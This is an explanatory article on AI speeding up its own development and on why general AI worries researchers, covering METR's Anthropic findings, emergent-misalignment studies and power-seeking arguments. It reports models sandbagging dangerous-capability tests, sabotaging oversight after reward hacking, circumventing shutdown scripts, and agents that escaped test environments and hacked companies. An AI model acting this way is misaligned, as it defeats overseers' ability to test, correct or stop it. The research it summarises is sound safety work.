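AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and find faults in the models they are building. If a new model is better at this work than the last one, the company can finish its successor sooner, and that successor may help even more. This loop could accelerate progress even if the company's staff and chips grew no faster than before.

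People use the term recursive self-improvement, or RSI, for two very different things. OpenAI defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", which is already happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement, which nobody has built. Most of the worry about an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability, is about systems that could build their own successors.

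### When the loop keeps itself going

Better AI speeds up AI research, but the research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. This feedback loop can sustain itself only if each gain in capability raises research output by more than it raises the work needed for the next gain.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of models. In a fading loop, each generation makes research 1.25 times as fast, but the next one needs 1.5 times as much research, so it takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 14.4 months. In a growing loop, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next one needs only 1.25 times as much research, so it takes 12 × 1.25 ÷ 1.5 = 10 months.

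| Generation | Months to build in the fading loop | Months to build in the growing loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 5.8 |

AI does speed up research in the fading loop, where the fifth generation takes 25 months instead of the 61 it would take without AI. But each generation still takes longer than the one before, so a company can truthfully report that AI has made its research much faster even when its loop is far from sustaining itself.

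Suppose the company in the fading loop also added enough staff and chips to make research 1.2 times as fast with each generation. Multiplied by the gain from AI, that gives 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, exactly enough to cancel the extra difficulty. A new generation would arrive every 12 months, and an outsider who saw only the release dates couldn't tell how much AI had contributed.

Economists often state the same condition in terms of doublings. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently gives the company twice as many AI researchers. Progress then keeps speeding up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could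 be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Any answer involves a good deal of extrapolation, since the available data come from research that people did or directed.

### Why faster coding is not faster progress

AI has so far sped up its own development mostly by helping with programming. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and developing better methods also requires computing power for experiments. Better methods, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

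A researcher might spend three days writing the code for an experiment that then takes three days to run. If a tool wrote the code instantly, the experiment would still take three days to run, so she could work at most twice as fast. She could get around this by running several experiments at once, but only if she had enough chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up a larger share of researchers' time.

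Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled an individual researcher's output. For instance, if research output rose with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the output.

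The calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, but agents may write longer or worse code than people. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the math but no other person did. Even if the figure is right, the company's progress would speed up by less, because its experiments also need chips. Anthropic estimated that its overall research speed-up at the time of Mythos was well under a factor of two.

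### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the passages of METR's report that Zvi quotes, the researchers saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
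- past gains in the efficiency of training methods
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

They also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

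Press accounts give other ranges because they describe different things. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. It also reports a drop to 1.4 when they included other companies' models, which suggests that at least some of the apparent speed-up is specific to Anthropic or to how it scores models.

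The estimate also depends on a few unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7-fold in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if growth is still picking up, as some of the data suggest. It may also have overestimated the acceleration, for example by giving too little weight to causes other than AI.

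### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's researchers would have been surprised beforehand by a large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on larger training runs, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to double the pace of progress.

METR doesn't think that faster growth in training compute caused the speedup, so better methods would have to account for much of it. If methods normally supply 60% to 80% of progress, as *My picture of the present in AI* suggests, and everything else kept its old pace, methods would have to improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. That would take many more researchers, much more computing power for experiments, a run of unusually good ideas, or a lot of help from AI.

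METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for nearly ten of the twelve extra months of progress. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Similarly, Anthropic attributed Mythos's gains to human research done without significant help from AI. AI therefore probably didn't start the acceleration, even if it now causes most of it.

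People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that AI will soon make larger contributions on its own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

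A doubling of pace over a year doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Researchers who switch from writing code by hand to supervising agents get a large gain, but they can make that switch only once. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising with each generation of AI, even if staff and chips grew only at their old rate. METR found no strong sign of diminishing returns and sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration, although it warns that it may have missed important obstacles.

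### Evidence that nobody outside can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and said it cut heavily because the details "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, and conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

METR's conclusions depend on material that Anthropic removed, though METR was allowed to say so. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The missing evidence might not settle the matter anyway, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

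METR's independence therefore matters a lot. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing that might want to look fast to investors and safe to regulators. For these reasons, METR's criticisms of Anthropic are more persuasive than its praise would be.

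In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL reports that, in METR's view, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

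Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under that policy.

### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the estimate staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

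Anthropic's earlier claims met the same objection. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research asked the company to publish the exact survey question and how long people had spent on it, and to say if it didn't consider the survey very meaningful. Redwood would expect powerful AI much sooner if the fourfold productivity figure were true.

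People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is a good reason to distrust polls about AI's effect on productivity.

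METR tried to repeat the trial and found that the method was becoming unreliable. The trial needs developers to do some tasks without AI, and the tasks on which they expected AI to help most tended to be missing from the study. The study probably also missed the keenest users of AI, and its lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, may have put some people off. METR (2026) therefore thinks its new estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low. Careful trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, and although surveys are easy to run, METR trusts them least.

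Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes charge of the work under human supervision. In September it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by its own models. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from this data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, but six months of data, starting near zero, is a weak basis for a trend. The 26% figure is also compatible with METR's finding that people still make the most important contributions, since much of research is routine.

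### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November report describes heavier use of agents but a much smaller speed-up. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's public trend, compared with the 1.9 times METR found for Anthropic.

The baselines explain some of the difference. Epoch's trend since late 2024 already includes the jump that came with reasoning models, so it is a high baseline. METR's comparison period for Anthropic begins earlier, in March 2024, when the company's growth may have been unusually slow. Anthropic may also be getting more out of AI than OpenAI is.

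The use of agents inside OpenAI has grown much faster than the index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents now do 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. At list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

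OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 12, probably because people think harder about the value of agents when asked to give up colleagues for them.

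The agents' usefulness depends on the type of work. On their own, they successfully answered technical questions 72% of the time, but launched training runs only 35% of the time and built environments for training and testing models 29% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. But researchers reported that agents had cut the time needed to test an experimental tool from several days to one.

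OpenAI's staff say people came up with most of the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on pretraining had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure how long that would last.

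OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company noted that its researchers had also received more computing power. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

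### Can AI agents do research on their own?

In an independent test, a team centred at Princeton University, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. It then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

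AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong, based on more than 100 hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never changed course. When they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the problems that the experts later found, but they added caveats to their results instead of trying something else. Both agents left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

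Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. But METR's staff saw a similar weakness in November, when none of the tests that newer models designed for them was useful. Agents still seem weak at choosing what to study and recognizing when an idea has failed.

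AI could still speed up its own development without agents that can choose research questions. If people supply the ideas and agents do everything else, research moves faster until the supply of good ideas becomes the limit. Full recursive self-improvement would need agents that also choose the questions.

### Is the loop too weak to take off?

In the spring, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. METR's findings for October point to a larger effect. Ramez Naam still doubts that there is a strong feedback loop, because Anthropic's spending is rising and he finds slow progress on real tasks.

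METR is confident about the computing power Anthropic uses to train models, but that is only part of the argument about spending. Anthropic can also spend more on researchers, experiments and hours of work by agents. METR had data on staff numbers and agent spending and still credits AI with most of the speed-up, but outsiders can't check how it separated these causes.

Paying for more agents also makes it harder to separate the loop's effect from that of ordinary investment. If better models do more research at the same cost, AI is speeding up its own development. But if the company gets faster progress only by spending 60% more on agents from one month to the next, progress will slow when the money or the chips run out. In the fading loop, new generations kept arriving every 12 months only with added resources.

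OpenAI's figures can support either side of this dispute. Agents' work rose 11-fold while the index grew only 1.2 times as fast as before, which suggests that extra agent work brings little extra progress, as Naam would expect. But most of that rise is recent, and a model released in October draws on research that began months earlier. If agents' work in the autumn of 2026 made a large difference, it would first show in models released in 2027.

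## Why does generality worry researchers more than skill at one task?

A chess engine can't help design a better chess engine, because it only plays chess. A system that speeds up AI research has to be broad enough to write programs, read papers and plan experiments, and that breadth worries researchers for other reasons too. People will use a general system in ways its makers never tested. Its useful skills can also do harm. It may have many ways to pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, and it can take over tasks in many jobs at once. Some of these arguments have much better evidence than others.

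### More uses than anyone can test

The argument from testing has two premises:

1. Tests show that a system is safe only in uses that resemble the tests.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general system.

If both are true, some uses will go untested, and people may discover a fault only when it harms someone.

The film recommender takes in a user and a film, so its makers can test it on a fair sample of both. If a general model could attempt 500 kinds of task in 50 languages with any one of 40 software tools, there would be a million combinations, and a team that checked 10,000 would have covered 1%.

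Covering 1% isn't enough, because the model may behave differently in the other 99%. A language model's behaviour on tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts. Some models that refused a harmful request answered it when the user put it in the past tense. In another experiment, models trained to sound warmer made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

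Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which a chess engine can't do. In experiments, some scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous skills after reading that a high score would restrict their use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a test may omit the tools, users and permissions a system will have in real use. It adds that showing a system can do something reveals little about when the system will try.

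Developers of narrow systems face a milder version of this problem. Kuaishou's engineers learned that their recommender favoured low-quality reposts only after they had built it, and researchers needed years of experiments to find out how feeds affect people's opinions. The argument from testing shows that breadth makes tests less informative, but not how bad an untested failure would be, which depends on the system's abilities and on what people have connected it to.

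### Useful skills that are also harmful

People want AI that can write software, explain science and make a persuasive case. Someone who can repair a program can usually find the flaw that lets an intruder in, and the persuasive skill that helps a health campaign also helps a fraudster. The argument is that broad training develops all of these skills together, so a developer can't supply the useful ones without the harmful ones.

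The evidence is strongest for computer security. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, but could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, although its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

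Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told NDTV that the combination of skills matters more than any one skill, and singled out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. For example, a hacker might need a program that exploits a flaw and an email that persuades an employee to open the program. A person using a separate narrow tool for each would still have to plan the attack and combine the parts, but a general agent could do all of this itself.

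The argument is weakest in its claim that the skills can't be separated. Developers can sometimes remove a skill by filtering the training data, and researchers have done this to keep models from learning about biological threats. Filtering probably works best for specialised knowledge, and nobody could use it to remove the ability to find software flaws while keeping the ability to fix them.

Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed one setting of their software so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Its users were chemists, however, and they still had only a list of molecules. A general model adds to the danger by giving people without training in chemistry some of the knowledge they lack,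 although they would still need materials and a laboratory.

Some specialised tools are also less narrow than they look. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 2 as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt a model that predicts protein shapes to related jobs, such as designing small proteins. This definition of "general-purpose" is much wider than one based on the range of human mental tasks, and anyone writing a rule that exempted "narrow" AI would have to choose between the two.

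### Bad habits that spread

Transfer makes general models useful, but it can also spread bad behaviour. In the best-known experiment showing this, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the end of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

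The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. A second AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

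Betley's team also trained a copy of the model on nearly identical examples in which the user wanted flawed code for a security course. This copy showed much less misalignment, which suggests the first model had learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give a customer bad code.

OpenAI researchers found the same effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

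Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies less so. Nadaf ran a similar experiment on a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Blocking a group of persona patterns throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untrained model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it isn't yet a practical remedy.

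Later work suggests the effect is less uniform. When Nadaf repeated the security-course comparison, copies trained on secretly flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The control copies, trained on the openly educational version, did so if anything more often, at 4.5% to 8.0%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison so far, with eight open models and 13 sets of training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same questions, and these controls showed almost no effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, outside the subject of the training. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

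(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The averages varied enormously, with no clear link to the size of the model:

| Model | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
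| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. That may be good news, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method may have reached fewer of its parts. Ministral also lost about seven points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Insecure code, Betley's original material, produced no misaligned answers to his eight questions when averaged over these models, but discrimination still rose, which a tester using only the standard questions would have missed.

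Other experiments differ on how easily developers can repair the damage. In OpenAI's tests, about 200 good examples reversed it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Steering its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed at first to fix a Qwen model with 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the quick fix largely disappeared. Changing the order and pace of training doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules and found none that clearly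 produced better behaviour.

The experiments are good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that ordinary training does, because researchers usually created the effect with deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it didn't become broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A chess engine trained on bad games would only play worse chess, but a developer who fine-tunes a general model on one subject has to check its behaviour in all the others.

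### Many ways to pursue the wrong goal

The most serious worry is that a general system could act against people on its own account. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises, all about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
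2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals we intend will be much harder to build than agents with other goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with other goals will seek power over people, with large effects.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

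Breadth matters most at the fourth and fifth steps. A program that can only schedule deliveries can cut costs only by changing the schedule, but an agent that can also write emails, move money and break into computers could bully a supplier or hide an invoice.

The usual argument for the fourth premise is that power helps with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one ending, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four endings is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on is better in three cases out of four. The weak point is the assumption that the endings are equally likely to be preferred, because developers don't pick an agent's goals at random.

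Thorstad objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe depends on agents caring so little about anything else that they would accept humans permanently losing control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He thinks this idea may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do unless we know its goals, but is more helpful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

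AI systems have learned goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place kept going to that place after researchers moved the coin. Another agent was trained to stack one toy brick on another, but its reward depended on the height of the first brick's upper edge when it let go, so it stood that brick on end and let it fall. These were simple systems, though, and Thorstad argues that broad knowledge makes such misunderstandings less likely. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and explained its reasons.

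Broad understanding gives GPT-4o a real advantage over the brick-stacking agent. But after Betley's team trained it on flawed code, some of its answers were hostile to humanity. A model can know what people mean and still behave badly, just as a fraudster usually knows what honesty requires. However, it took deliberately bad examples to change GPT-4o this way.

### Avoiding shutdown

People may not be able to rely on switching off a misbehaving agent, because an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent this. It can't finish the job once it is off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this claim. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and being switched off is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off if it does nothing and a 10% chance if it interferes. Interfering has an expected value of 0.9 and doing nothing 0.7, so it interferes.

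The proof assumes that the agent cares about results, not about whether it interfered. If the agent counted interfering as a loss of 0.5, the value of interfering would fall to 0.4, and it would leave the button alone. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares the case with a dog that wants to eat something foul on a walk but drops it when asked. He also warns that some technical methods for making agents accept shutdown considerably reduce the agents' performance.

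Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 leading models by giving them a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 always complied and o3 resisted in 2% of cases, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4 resisted in 2% of cases even when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

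Thorstad takes these results as weak evidence of danger. The task was harmless, one model accounted for most of the resistance, and Google DeepMind researchers eliminated it in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut down. The models had been told to finish the problems, so many of them may have been following that instruction rather than protecting themselves. In a real emergency, though, the person ordering a shutdown may not have time to find the right wording.

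In 2026, agents from leading AI companies went further than those in these experiments. They ignored their instructions during tests, and in some cases escaped their test environments and hacked into real companies, according to TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster. The incidents show that agents will exceed their authority when they have the skill and the opportunity, but not that any of them wanted lasting power.

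### Breadth, agency and access

A system can be broad without acting, and it can act without being broad:

| | Gives answers | Takes actions |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | AlphaFold | A share-trading program |
| Many kinds of task | A chatbot without tools | An agent with email, a bank account and a company's passwords |

Some of the danger that people attribute to breadth comes from a system's ability to act without adequate supervision. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was very narrow, but it could place orders and nobody stopped it in time.

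Bengio and colleagues write that, to escape human control, an AI system needs sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the chance. They judge a setting by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with an account on a cloud computing service might be able to copy itself, while a customer-service chatbot running the same model could not. The company that deploys the model can therefore reduce the danger without making the model narrower.

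Agency and access are better predictors than breadth of how much damage a system can do directly. Breadth still matters, because a broad agent can do more with the same access. A trading program could lose a fortune, but it couldn't write to the bank to explain away the loss. People also have more reason to give a broad system access. A company gains little by connecting AlphaFold to its internal systems, but a general agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach, and firms fear falling behind rivals that grant more access. Some researchers hope to avoid this by building broad systems that make predictions but do not act.

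### Many jobs at once

In the past, workers replaced by machines have usually moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. A weaver might become a clerk. The argument about jobs is that a general system could learn the clerk's job too, leaving workers with fewer other jobs to move to. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich economies and 40% in emerging ones.

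"Affect" can mean help as well as replace, and the evidence of replacement is limited so far. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment, but there are effects in particular jobs and age groups. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one freelance site had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, while other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. In the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment has fallen for young workers and held steady or grown for older ones.

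Economists disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. If it does, wages and employment could fall a long way. If it doesn't, then judging by history, new tasks will appear and many workers will end up better off, though displaced workers have often suffered first. Today's models are well short of doing every task, so the argument is about a possible future, not the present labour market.

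In AI research, breadth has mattered less than one might expect, because AI has helped mainly with programming, and a narrow programming system might have provided much of that help. Breadth will matter more if AI also takes over deciding what to study, which people still do.

Using one system for many jobs also means that a single fault can disrupt all of them. A small number of models now support services in health care, finance and education. A fault in a film recommender gives people bad suggestions, but a fault in a widely used general model can affect a hospital and a bank on the same day.

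### Who controls a general system

According to TVW, Yann LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He has said that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI. By contrast, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, told the broadcaster that building it with today's methods would go "catastrophically wrong".

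Generality worries LeCun too. X's ranking algorithm shifted some users' political opinions just by choosing which posts they saw. An assistant that answers questions, summarises the news and drafts letters would influence far more of a person's life, and a few companies would decide how it behaved. Most notable models of 2024 came from the United States (64.5%) or China (24.2%).

The two fears lead to different policies. Releasing models openly would spread control more widely, but nobody can recall an open model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Strict licensing would make dangerous models easier to supervise but might protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. Reducing either danger therefore means accepting some of the other.

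### Why speed makes each problem worse

People need time to deal with each of these problems, and fast progress leaves them less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Claude Mythos Preview appeared within months and was measured at 80% success on tasks that take a person four hours. The report drew on work published before December 2025, so parts of it were out of date by the summer.

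Testing suffers first, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the results may describe a model the company is about to replace.

Safety research takes time too. Betley's team reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, and in November 2026 researchers were still proposing ways to measure it, mostly on models much weaker than the best ones. AI could in principle speed up this work, but it is still weak at research that software can't check. For now, AI probably speeds up building new models more than studying their dangers.

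Major laws usually take years to draft and put into effect, and by then the models they were written for may be far behind the newest ones. Details also go out of date. For example, some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A government that acts early, however, may write an ineffective measure into law. Bengio and colleagues call this trade-off the "evidence dilemma", and faster progress makes it worse by shortening the time between the first warning and the harm.

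For workers, the pace may matter as much as the final result. If AI takes over jobs held by 10% of the workforce over 20 years, that is 0.5% of workers a year. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year, so employers could make most of the change by not replacing people who leave. Over two years, it would be 5% of workers a year, and many mid-career workers would have to find new work at the same time.

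## Who shares the concern, and when do they expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will overtake people and what might go wrong. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, the group thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts did not release the results until September 2026, and the respondents had answered before seeing any of the models of 2025 or 2026.

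The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence". As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, this means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimated when its chance would reach 50%:

| Survey | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

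If these forecasts had no bias, new information would push the date later about as often as earlier. The date moved earlier every time, by 19 years in total, which suggests that researchers as a group kept underestimating the pace of progress.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

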